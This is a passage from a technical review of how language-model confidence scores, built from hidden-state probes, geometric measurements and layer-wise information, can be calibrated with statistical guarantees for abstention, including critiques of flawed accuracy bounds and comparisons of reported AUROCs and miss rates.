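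Searching for the lowest passing threshold makes the problem worse. Suppose a probe's confidence is noise and its forecasts are right 80% of the time at every threshold. If any validation score can serve as a threshold, the search succeeds whenever the single most confident forecast is correct, because one out of one is 100%. It therefore returns a threshold at least 80% of the time, and every threshold it returns falls short of the promised 90% accuracy. More validation data doesn't fix this, although the threshold would then usually be so high that the system hardly ever acts.

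The correction is fixed-sequence testing, which Dong and colleagues apply to their own stopping rules. They fix the list of thresholds before looking at any calibration label, using the scores of separate training questions, and test from the strictest to the loosest until one fails. The p-value for each threshold is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 10%, and the threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ. The procedure can certify a threshold with a true error rate above 10% only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

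Dong and colleagues limit the share of all questions lost, so they count errors over the whole calibration set. Limiting the error rate among confident forecasts instead requires counting the forecasts above each threshold, as in the table. With δ = 0.10, the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the system would use 0.90 and make 80 forecasts instead of 150. The first threshold on the list must let through at least 22 forecasts, because with fewer it fails even if every forecast is correct.

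This correction gets smaller as data accumulate. With 50 forecasts above the threshold, 49 (98%) must be right, but with 500, about 92% is enough. Ashok and May used up to 50,000 examples per dataset for training and validation together, so the uncorrected rule was probably close to correct on their larger datasets. It is riskier when the probe is rarely confident. In one such task, the probe predicted whether the model would follow instructions to write its answer in JSON, a structured data format. The probe was never confident on one of the three datasets, and on at least one of the others only 84% of its confident forecasts were right, six points below the 90% target. A single result like this doesn't show that calibration failed, because the test sample is also subject to chance and even a valid certificate fails with probability δ. But Ashok and May never state a δ, so we can't tell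 how often to expect such a shortfall.

They also tested transfer by training and calibrating the probe on all but one dataset of a given task, then using it on the one left out. No finite-sample correction would cover this, because the new questions aren't exchangeable with the calibration questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the probe still cut computation by 68% for a loss of 0.4 points. Over all the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, the average saving was 81% and the average loss 2.3 points. The probe seems overconfident on unfamiliar data, since it acted more often and erred more often there, but the comparison is loose because the 65% average without transfer covers three more kinds of task. When Dong and colleagues moved certified stopping rules between tasks, the losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new task brought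 them back under the limit in every pair.

### What the model will say and whether it is true

Even with a valid certificate, a behaviour probe would guarantee only that its forecast matches the model's behaviour. If the model is wrong on 30% of the questions where the probe is confident, a probe that forecasts the model's answers perfectly will forecast a wrong answer on that same 30%.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, make the same distinction for probes that decide when a reasoning model can stop. One of their probes predicts whether the answer so far is correct, and another predicts whether it matches the answer the model would give after its full reasoning. Only the first needs questions with known answers. If no threshold is good enough, a system that guarantees a match with the full-reasoning answer can always let the model finish, which brings the mismatch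 to zero. A system that guarantees correct answers has to be able to abstain because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the model may never reach the right answer even if it finishes.

For the second target, Ashok and May trained probes on the multiple-choice questions to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, and accuracy was "consistently poor and near random". Their explanation is that a probe can only find what the hidden state already encodes, so it cannot detect errors when the hidden state lacks the information needed to identify them. If that were true in general, no probe could support abstention before the model answers.

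### Predicting correctness from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, got a much better result with an even simpler probe. They let six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer trivia questions, and saved the hidden state at the end of each question. They then averaged the states for questions answered correctly (μ₁) and for those answered wrongly (μ₀). The probe is the line between the two averages:

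w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages, so a positive score means the hidden state lies on the "correct" side. Training consists of computing these two averages, and about 2,560 questions worked as well as nearly 50,000.

They trained the probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on text embeddings of the same questions from a separate OpenAI model, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

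| Test questions | Probe | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

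Outside TriviaQA and GSM8K, the probe gave the best ranking in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Hidden states evidently carry some information about what a model knows that can't be inferred from a question's topic. On TriviaQA, though, the embeddings did better than the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible classifier trained on them (gradient-boosted trees) beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90. Guarantees apply only to familiar questions like these, and an operator without access to the model's internals could have ranked these questions at least as well from their text. The comparison may slightly underrate hidden states, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues deliberately kept the probe simple and a fitted classifier might extract more information from them.

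Some of the models replied "I don't know" to a few questions, even though the prompt pressed them to answer. Those questions scored lower on the probe than questions the models tried and got wrong, so the direction learned from right and wrong answers also tracks the models' own abstentions. The direction may largely measure familiarity. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, the highest-scoring questions included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model's answer was ten years out. An abstention threshold would miss errors of that kind.

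Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report rankings and set no threshold with a guarantee, though an operator could calibrate one on their score.

### Why one correctness probe failed and the other worked

Differences in model or layer do not explain the disagreement. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B and probed the last prompt token at a middle layer (layer 18 for Ashok and May, layer 14 for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues). The second group's probe reached 0.80 on TriviaQA with this model.

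The question format is a more plausible explanation. Ashok and May reduced every multiple-choice question to two options, so a model that only guesses is right about half the time. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice for this reason. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 40. If the questions are open-ended, nearly all the guesses are wrong, and a probe that perfectly separates answers from guesses has an AUROC of almost 1. With two options, about 20 guesses are right, and the same probe reaches only 0.875 because it can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Guessing therefore lowers a good probe's AUROC, but would reduce it to chance only if the model could answer very few questions without guessing.

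Two-option questions may pose another difficulty for a linear probe. At layer 18 the hidden state already indicates which option the model will choose. The answer is correct if the model chooses A and A is true, or chooses B and B is true, and wrong in the two mixed cases. No single direction separates the correct cases from the wrong ones, even if the hidden state encodes both the model's choice and the true option. With open-ended trivia, a probe can instead rely on how familiar the subject is. Neither group tested this conjecture.

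The measures also differ. Ashok and May judged the probe by its accuracy, which depends on a single cut-off. If the model is right on most questions, a probe can rank its answers usefully and still give nearly all of them a better-than-even chance of being correct. Its accuracy is then no better than that of always predicting "correct". Ashok and May also report the failure in one short paragraph without figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the six-model comparison.

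Having the model explain its answer first probably doesn't account for the failure either. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, before it began to reason. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe's AUROC was about 0.85 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On nearly 3,000 other competition problems, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort increased, which suggests that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. The average over three datasets also fell, from 0.78 to 0.64, but this is weaker evidence because one of the three has only 30 questions, and the model got just two of those wrong at high effort.

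The same work helps to explain the failure on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, but their trivia probe did well on simple sums. GSM8K problems take several steps, and their models solved only 11% to 44% of them, which suggests that the models mostly answered without working through the steps. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69%. Logistic probes trained on GSM8K in those tests reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77, and probes trained on MATH reached 0.52 to 0.73 on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' method also improved when they trained it on GSM8K, classifying about two thirds of the questions correctly instead of half. Hidden states therefore carry a signal about multi-step problems, but a probe trained on trivia does not detect it. In *Code Correctness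 Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe trained on programming tasks also predicted from the last prompt token whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length.

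## Confidence from the geometry of hidden states

A linear probe can use any direction in the hidden state that helps to predict correctness. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a few geometric quantities, chosen in advance, at every layer. They train a small model to turn these quantities into a confidence score and set an abstention threshold on that score. They claim that the threshold guarantees a minimum answer rate and a minimum accuracy among the answers given. The score ranks answers well, but the proof of the accuracy guarantee has a gap.

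### What the method measures

Each layer changes a token's hidden state in two steps. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block, a small neural network that works on one token at a time, adds its own output. Xu and colleagues start from the idea that MLP blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge, so the blocks' effect on the hidden state should differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. MLP blocks added more than five times as much as attention did to the gap between real and invented entities, measured along the direction that separates them. The support is only indirect because recognising an invented name is a different task from judging one's own answer.

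Contribution is the share of the updated hidden state that comes from a given block. If a vector z is the sum of several parts, the share of part i is

max(0, ‖z‖₁ − ‖z − zᵢ‖₁) / Σⱼ max(0, ‖z‖₁ − ‖z − zⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose z is (4, 2), made up of (3, 1) from the MLP block and (1, 1) from everything before it. The length of z is 6. The MLP part lies 2 away from z, which leaves 4, and the other part lies 4 away, which leaves 2. The MLP block's share is therefore 4/6, or 67%. A part that points away from the result gets a share of zero.

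Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) devised this formula in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* to trace which input words influence a prediction. They avoided Euclidean length because a few entries of a hidden state are often far larger than the rest and would dominate once squared. *ICR Probe* (2025) had already used the contributions of attention and MLP blocks to detect hallucinations.

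Rotation is the angle between the hidden state before a block (a) and after it (b):

θ = arccos( a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

Xu and colleagues focus on angles because stretching the final hidden state doesn't change the most likely next token, but rotating it can. They also state an angle below which rotation is guaranteed not to change that token. Their proof drops a factor of two and so supports only about half that angle, but the later steps of the method don't depend on the limit.

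Alignment is the angle between the hidden state and the average hidden state of the model's correct answers at the same point in the network. The method also measures the hidden state's angle to the average for wrong answers. Xu and colleagues call the questions in a reference set that the model got right "in-distribution" and those it got wrong "out-of-distribution".

On the reference sets, correct answers had both larger contributions and larger rotations, and they lay closer to the average for correct answers. The second finding is partly an artifact of the method, because the reference answers also defined the averages. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector tends to lie closer to an average that includes it, even if the grades are random.

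### From 252 numbers to one score

The method takes each measurement at every MLP block and at the attention block that follows it, which gives 2L − 1 values for a model with L layers. The four measurements (contribution, rotation and the two alignments) therefore give 8L − 4 values for each token of the answer, or 252 for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

Two distances then summarise these numbers. Let ν be the list of measurements for one token, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the same measurements over tokens from correct reference answers. The Mahalanobis distance is

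d = √((ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ))

This distance measures how unusual the token is relative to the normal spread. If one measurement typically varies by 2 among correct answers, a token that differs from the mean by 6 is three units away. The covariance also accounts for measurements that rise and fall together. A second distance uses the mean and covariance from wrong answers. Tokens of a correct answer should be close to the correct group and far from the wrong group.

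A calibrator made of gradient-boosted decision trees takes the two distances and the model's original confidence in the token, and returns a new confidence. Xu and colleagues combine these over the whole answer as a perplexity:

u = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pₜ is the calibrated confidence in token t. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an uncertainty u of 1.41, and complete confidence in every token would give 1. The system answers when u is low enough. Unlike probes that use only the prompt, this score requires the model to write its answer first, but it doesn't require repeated samples.

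### The promised answer rate

Most of the methods described so far let an operator choose an error limit and then see how many questions the system can answer. Xu and colleagues instead let the operator choose an answer rate of 1 − α. They sort the n calibration questions from lowest to highest uncertainty and set the threshold to the uncertainty at position (n + 1)(1 − α). By the usual ranking argument, the system answers a new question with probability at least 1 − α.

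This guarantee is sound, but only on average over calibration sets. If scores have no ties and the questions are drawn independently, the true answer rate for a particular threshold follows a beta distribution, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for set coverage. With 199 calibration questions and a guaranteed rate of 50%, half of calibration sets give a true rate below 50%, and one in ten gives a rate below about 45%. An error of a few points in the answer rate rarely does much harm.

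### The promised accuracy

The second promise is a lower limit on the share of given answers that are correct. Xu and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) / P(answered)

They find a value for each term on the right:

- For P(answered | correct), they look only at the c calibration questions that the model got right. The ranking argument works within this group too, so if the threshold lies at position (c + 1)(1 − β) among them, the system answers a new question that the model gets right with probability at least 1 − β.
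- For P(correct), they use c/n, the model's accuracy on the calibration set.
- P(answered) is about 1 − α, and the ranking argument shows that it exceeds this by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties.

Apart from that last small term, the promised minimum accuracy is (1 − β)(c/n)/(1 − α).

The gap is in the first two values. The proof requires the model's true accuracy, but c/n is only an estimate and may be too high. The ranking argument also requires β to be fixed before calibration, but here it depends on where the threshold falls among the correct calibration answers.

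Suppose the model is right on 50% of all questions and on 70% of those above the threshold. An operator calibrates on 199 questions and asks for an answer rate of 50%, so 100 calibration answers pass. The table compares an average calibration set with a lucky one.

| | Average set | Lucky set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among all 199 | 100 | 106 |
| Correct among the 100 that pass | 70 | 76 |
| 1 − β | 70/101 = 69.3% | 76/107 = 71.0% |
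| c/n | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Promised minimum accuracy | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Exact binomial limit (90% confidence) | 63% | 69% |
| True accuracy among answers | 70% | 70% |

With the lucky calibration set, the operator gets a guarantee of at least 74.9% accuracy for a system that is right 70% of the time. About 11% of calibration sets are at least this lucky, and about 38% produce a guarantee above the true 70%.

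The formula is less conservative than it looks because most of it cancels. The correct answers that pass are a share 1 − β of the c correct answers, and all the answers that pass are a share 1 − α of the n questions. Dividing the first count by the second gives almost exactly the observed accuracy among the accepted calibration answers, here 70 or 76 out of 101. Using 101 instead of 100 as the denominator lowers the result slightly but doesn't account for chance variation in the calibration sample. Ashok and May's rule for behaviour probes also treated an observed accuracy as a bound.

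The exact binomial limit in the table is the certificate introduced at the start, with δ = 0.10. Because the operator fixes the answer rate beforehand, there is only one threshold to test, so δ does not have to be divided among several. The threshold still depends on the calibration scores, but Balaji proves that the limit remains valid if it is computed only from answers strictly above the threshold. In the example, 99 answers remain, of which 30 are wrong in the average set and 24 in the lucky one. In both cases, the certified accuracy is six percentage points lower than the figure from Xu and colleagues' formula. Across calibration sets, it overstates the true accuracy at most 10% of the time.

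Xu and colleagues' formula is hard to defend as a guarantee about the average over calibration sets. That average is a fixed number, while their bound changes with every calibration set, so the bound can't always stay below the average unless it includes a margin for chance variation. Guarantees about averages are legitimate. Wang and colleagues' stability-compensated method, for example, limits the error rate among answers, averaged over calibration draws, and they state that this implies nothing for an individual threshold.

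Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, found similar mistakes in earlier work on systems that accept a prediction only when its conformal set contains one label. Several papers had given incorrect error rates for the accepted predictions. One formula was correct when the system receives the true label after each prediction and keeps updating, but with a fixed calibration set it was only approximately correct, and only if the set was large. The corrected version needs a second parameter, like δ in a certificate, for the chance that calibration goes wrong.

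Xu and colleagues also tested their method at answer rates from 10% to 90%, reshuffling the calibration and test questions 1,000 times, and report that accuracy among answers behaved as their theory predicts. This is good evidence about typical performance, but averages over many splits can't reveal the problem, because the formula is close to correct on average. In the example, the guaranteed accuracy would average about 69%, just below the true 70%, even though it would be too high for more than a third of calibration sets. The excess also shrinks with more data. With 1,000 accepted calibration answers instead of 100, a calibration set lucky enough to occur one time in ten would overstate the accuracy by about two points instead of five.

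### How well the score ranks answers

The flaw in the proof doesn't affect the score, which an operator could combine with a valid certificate. Xu and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, using six datasets of factual questions, common misconceptions, science, maths and common sense. They used half of each dataset as the reference set, 30% to train the calibrator, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing.

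To grade the answers, a language model first rewrote each answer and its reference answer as full statements, and a second model accepted the answer if the two statements were similar enough. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then reviewed only the rejected answers, and could overturn a rejection if they agreed. Their review catches correct answers that the second model wrongly rejected, but not wrong answers that it accepted.

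On average, 75.0% of the answers given were correct. This figure is hard to interpret because the datasets varied so much in difficulty. The published results include precision-recall scores, which equal the model's base accuracy when answers are ranked at random. Judging by the results for rankings at or near chance, Llama 3.2 3B was right on about 15% of the maths problems in GSM8K, and Llama 3 8B on about 90% of the science questions in SciQ. If a method promised to answer 50% of those maths problems, at least 70% of its answers would be wrong even with a perfect ranking.

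AUROC gives a clearer comparison. Xu and colleagues compared their score with eight others, including perplexity, semantic entropy, the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, and SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to the words that matter most. Almost all of these need no labelled answers for training, whereas the geometric score uses 80% of each dataset for its reference set and calibrator. In an appendix, the researchers therefore add the same kind of trained calibrator to seven of the eight. Each cell in the table lists the AUROCs for Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B in that order, and the baseline columns show the best baseline for each model and dataset.

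| Dataset | Geometric score | Best baseline | Best calibrated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.72, 0.63 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.82, 0.81, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.77, 0.74 |
| SciQ | 0.81, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.80, 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 0.71, 0.78, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.77, 0.62 | 0.56, 0.76, 0.67 |
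| CommonsenseQA | 0.72, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 |

The geometric score came first or tied for first in all 18 combinations. This is a strong result, since the best baseline differs from row to row and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to choose. In half the combinations, though, its lead over the best uncalibrated baseline was 0.05 or less.

The largest lead was on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy was close to chance there, with AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.52, as one would expect if the models repeat the same misconception in every sample. TruthfulQA has only about 800 questions, which leaves about 80 for calibration and 80 for testing, so these AUROCs are imprecise. The small calibration set would also weaken any certificate. If half of the 80 calibration answers were accepted and 30 of those 40 were correct,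 the exact binomial limit would support a claim of only about 64% accuracy.

### Do the gains come from geometry or from labels?

Calibrating the baselines hardly changed the comparison. Xu and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage comes from the geometric signals and not from the extra training. They argue that a calibrator can do little to improve a single score that already rises steadily with the chance of error. This is mostly right, but it also makes the test weak, because a calibrator that rescales one score without reordering the answers can't change its AUROC. The few large changes came where the score didn't rise steadily with the chance of error. For Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, calibration raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.48 to 0.72.

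A fairer test would give the calibrator other rich inputs, such as the text of the question or the raw hidden state. A predictor using only the question text outperformed Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe on familiar questions. Xu and colleagues also drew their training and test questions from the same datasets, so their calibrator may have partly learned which kinds of questions each model gets wrong.

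Xu and colleagues also leave out the trained version of the closest competitor. One of their eight baselines is ATRMD, a score from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. It averages the Mahalanobis distances from an answer's hidden states to those of correct answers, after subtracting their distances to those of ordinary background text. Untrained ATRMD did poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests, with AUROCs from 0.41 to 0.71, and it is the only baseline they didn't calibrate. But Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend the trained version, in which a linear regression combines the distances from every layer with the probability of the whole answer.

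They tested the trained version on Llama 3.1 8B, using a measure where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.41 for answer probability alone and 0.22 for semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for answer probability and 0.17 for semantic entropy. It added less than 8% to the running time, while methods that sampled five extra answers added at least 315%. But when the training questions came only from other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA fell to 0.12, below that of answer probability. Xu and colleagues report no such test.

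It is also unclear whether designed measurements improve on a plain probe. Balaji's linear probe accepted on average about 3.3 times as many solutions as a score built from 51 designed features. Those features tracked how the hidden states changed between reasoning steps, so the result may not apply to features that track changes between layers. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's with trained distances, used without answer probability. The distances did better on TruthfulQA (0.25 against 0.11), the probe did better on TriviaQA (0.52 against 0.39), and the two scored nearly the same on GSM8K.

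## Confidence summed across layers, tested on unfamiliar subjects

Xu and colleagues did not test their geometric score on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a score on one exam subject and uses it on another. Half of the score comes from hidden states, decoded with the model's own output matrix rather than a trained probe, and half comes from agreement among sampled answers.

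### What the question adds at each layer

A model multiplies its last hidden state by an output matrix to get token probabilities. Applying the same matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) used this in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* to detect questions that a given passage can't answer. At each layer, they measured how much the passage helped the model predict the words of the question, then added up the results. They found that the amount of useful information rises and falls with depth, so measuring a single layer can be misleading.

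Wang, Kuang and colleagues apply the idea to a question x and a sampled answer y with T tokens. The average log-loss of the answer at layer ℓ is

H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ ln p_ℓ(yₜ | earlier answer tokens, x)

They compute it again with the question removed, take the difference, and add up the differences to get the layer-wise information (LI):

I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y | no question) − H_ℓ(y | x)

LI = Σ I_ℓ

A positive difference means the question made this answer more likely at that layer. In multiple-choice tests the answer is a single letter, so each layer contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the letter's probability with the question to its probability without it. The table shows a made-up model with three layers. Each cell gives the probability with the question, then without it.

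| Option | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 | 1.79 |

The model ends up preferring B, but it already leaned towards B before it was given the question. The question raised the model's confidence in D more than in B, so D has a higher LI.

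### Half of the score is agreement

The size of LI varies between questions and models, so Wang, Kuang and colleagues rescale it within each question. The sample with the lowest LI gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. They average the rescaled values over all samples that give the same answer, and then average the result with the answer's share of the samples:

F = 0.5 × (rescaled LI) + 0.5 × (share of samples)

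In the example, the rescaled values for A, B and D are 0, 0.65 and 1. If ten samples give A once, B six times and D three times, the combined scores are 0.05, 0.63 and 0.65, so D narrowly beats B, the majority answer.

The equal weights come from *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (2025), where the best ratio of internal consistency to frequency was close to 1:1. But that work used a different internal signal and evaluated it by the accuracy of the chosen answer, so equal weights may not be best here.

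The rescaling has odd effects on multiple-choice questions. If the samples contain only two different options, the one with the higher LI gets 1 and the other gets 0, however small the difference in LI. If 49 of 50 samples are B and one is D, but D has the higher LI, D beats B by 0.51 to 0.49.

When all the samples agree, the highest and lowest LI are the same, and the published formula gives a rescaled value of 0. Unless the code treats this case separately, every unanimous answer gets a combined score of 0.5, whether it is right or wrong. That is lower than D's score in the example, where D had only three of ten samples. The method then discards its internal evidence on errors that the model repeats in every sample, where that evidence would be most useful. Tan and colleagues found that trained probes could still detect many of these errors.

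### From a set of answers to an abstention

None of this affects the set-coverage guarantee, which holds for any score. The misfit score for each calibration question is 1 − F for the best-scoring correct answer among its samples. The prediction set for a new question contains every sampled answer whose misfit score is no higher than the calibrated threshold.

An operator can again turn these sets into abstentions by having the system answer only when the set holds exactly one answer. In the example, admitting scores of 0.60 or more gives the set {B, D}, so the system abstains. Raising the threshold to 0.64 leaves only D, so it answers, and raising it to 0.70 leaves nothing, so it abstains again. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish abstaining on an empty set, when no answer fits well enough, from abstaining on a set of several answers, when the system can't choose between them.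 *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a looser rule, under which the system defers only when the set is empty or exceeds the operator's maximum size. If that maximum is above one, the user sometimes gets a shortlist.

Set coverage does not limit the error rate among single-answer sets, which can be the sets that miss most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, reported miss rates by set size for Qwen2.5-14B on MedMCQA, a collection of four-option medical entrance exam questions. With answer frequency as the score and a target miss rate of 34%, sets with one answer missed the correct answer 34% of the time, those with two answers 29% and those with three 22%. Larger sets have more chances to include the correct answer. Abstaining on them may still help, since the top answer in a larger set could well be wrong more often than a lone answer.

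### When no sampled answer is correct

A prediction set built from samples can't contain an answer that the model never produced. Wang, Kuang and colleagues keep such questions in the calibration set and give them an infinite misfit score. If k of N calibration questions have no correct sample, the lowest miss rate the method can promise is

α_min = k / (N + 1)

Suppose 30 of 199 calibration questions have no correct sample, which gives a floor of 15%. For a 10% target, the threshold is the 180th lowest score, but only 169 scores are finite. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the set contains every sampled answer but still misses about 15% of the time. A finite threshold requires a target of at least 31/200, or 15.5%, because the 170th score is already infinite. *Beyond Surface Statistics* overlooks this case in its proof of validity, although it says in the main text that the guarantee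 is meaningful only above the floor.

Dropping the impossible questions from calibration would hide the problem, since users will still ask them. Drawing more samples can lower the floor on the error rate. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) instead guarantees, at any target, that the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries a flag warning that the answer may lie outside the samples. The flag gives an abstaining system a natural reason to decline, but it can be uninformative, because once the calibrated threshold extends past the most frequent answer, every unanimous answer gets a flag.

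The floor also depends on the subject. Wang, Wang and colleagues calculated it for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects with up to ten options per question. With 50 samples per question, the floor was 1.5% for psychology and 16.4% for chemistry. An operator who calibrated on psychology would have no reason to doubt a 10% target, but on chemistry no score could meet that target unless the system also declined some questions.

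### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Changing subjects can increase errors far more than the floor alone does. When Wang, Wang and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology with a target of 28%, the prediction sets missed the correct answer to 83% of the maths questions.

The proposed remedy, SConU, declines questions that look unlike the calibration set. It computes the entropy of the model's answers to a new question, then a p-value, (1 + w)/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration questions and w is the number of those with entropy at least as high. The system declines if the p-value is at or below the target level, because few calibration questions were this uncertain. With 199 calibration questions and a 20% level, it declines when w is 39 or less. In the psychology-to-maths example, this cut the miss rate to 15% among the questions that remained. A stricter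 version, SConU-Pro, counts a calibration question in w only if its own prediction set contains the correct answer, which lowers the p-values and makes the system decline more often.

Passing the test doesn't make a question exchangeable with the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that two questions can have the same entropy even when most sampled answers are right for one and nearly all are wrong for the other.

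Wang, Kuang and colleagues used SConU-Pro as their baseline on MMLU-Pro, with 50 samples per question and 100 random trials. The table gives averages over pairs of subjects.

| Model | Miss rate, SConU-Pro | Miss rate, layer-wise score | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, layer-wise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 |
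| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Average | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |

Smaller sets usually miss more often, so an improvement in both columns is good evidence of a better ranking. Set sizes fell most on difficult transfers involving maths, physics, chemistry and engineering.

The paper doesn't state the target for these averages, so we can't tell whether either method met it. A related figure uses targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. With every model, both methods' averages would miss a target of 10% but meet one of 20% or 30%.

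The evidence conflicts on which target the test on new subjects used. When calibration and test questions came from the same mix, the layer-wise score had average miss rates of 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% at the three targets. The 11.9% on new subjects is slightly above the first figure, which suggests a 10% target. With a 20% target, misses would have been rarer on unfamiliar subjects than the 16.9% on the same mix. But Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose protocol this test follows, set their targets above the highest floor of any subject, which was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. A 10% target would be far below that.

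Even if the average were within the target, some subject pairs could still exceed it, as the 83% on maths did. Wang, Kuang and colleagues say that their score ranks answers better when the subject changes, but that it doesn't restore the guarantee.

An operator who wants to abstain would also need to know how many sets contained one answer. An average size of 1.80 could mean that 60% of sets had one answer and 40% had three, or that 20% had one and 80% had two. The closest measure to selective error is one of misses by set size, which fell from 0.213 to 0.194 on average but rose slightly for Vicuna-13B. In the *SConU* results, this measure is at least as high as the average miss rate for any set size. If it has the same meaning here, single-answer sets were wrong at most about 19% of the time.

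### Smaller gains on familiar questions

When the subject didn't change, the improvement was smaller on MedMCQA, and results were mixed on the two open-ended datasets. CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage. The results below are for a 30% target, and each cell gives the figure for SConU-Pro, then the figure for the layer-wise score.

| Dataset | Model | Miss rate | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
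| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2%, 22.6% | 1.70, 1.63 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7%, 22.1% | 1.64, 1.58 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5%, 19.2% | 2.30, 1.98 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9%, 18.7% | 2.24, 1.92 |
| CoQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3%, 22.6% | 2.42, 2.09 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0%, 22.1% | 2.36, 2.03 |

On CoQA the miss rate did not improve, but the sets shrank by about 14%, so the ranking was probably still better.

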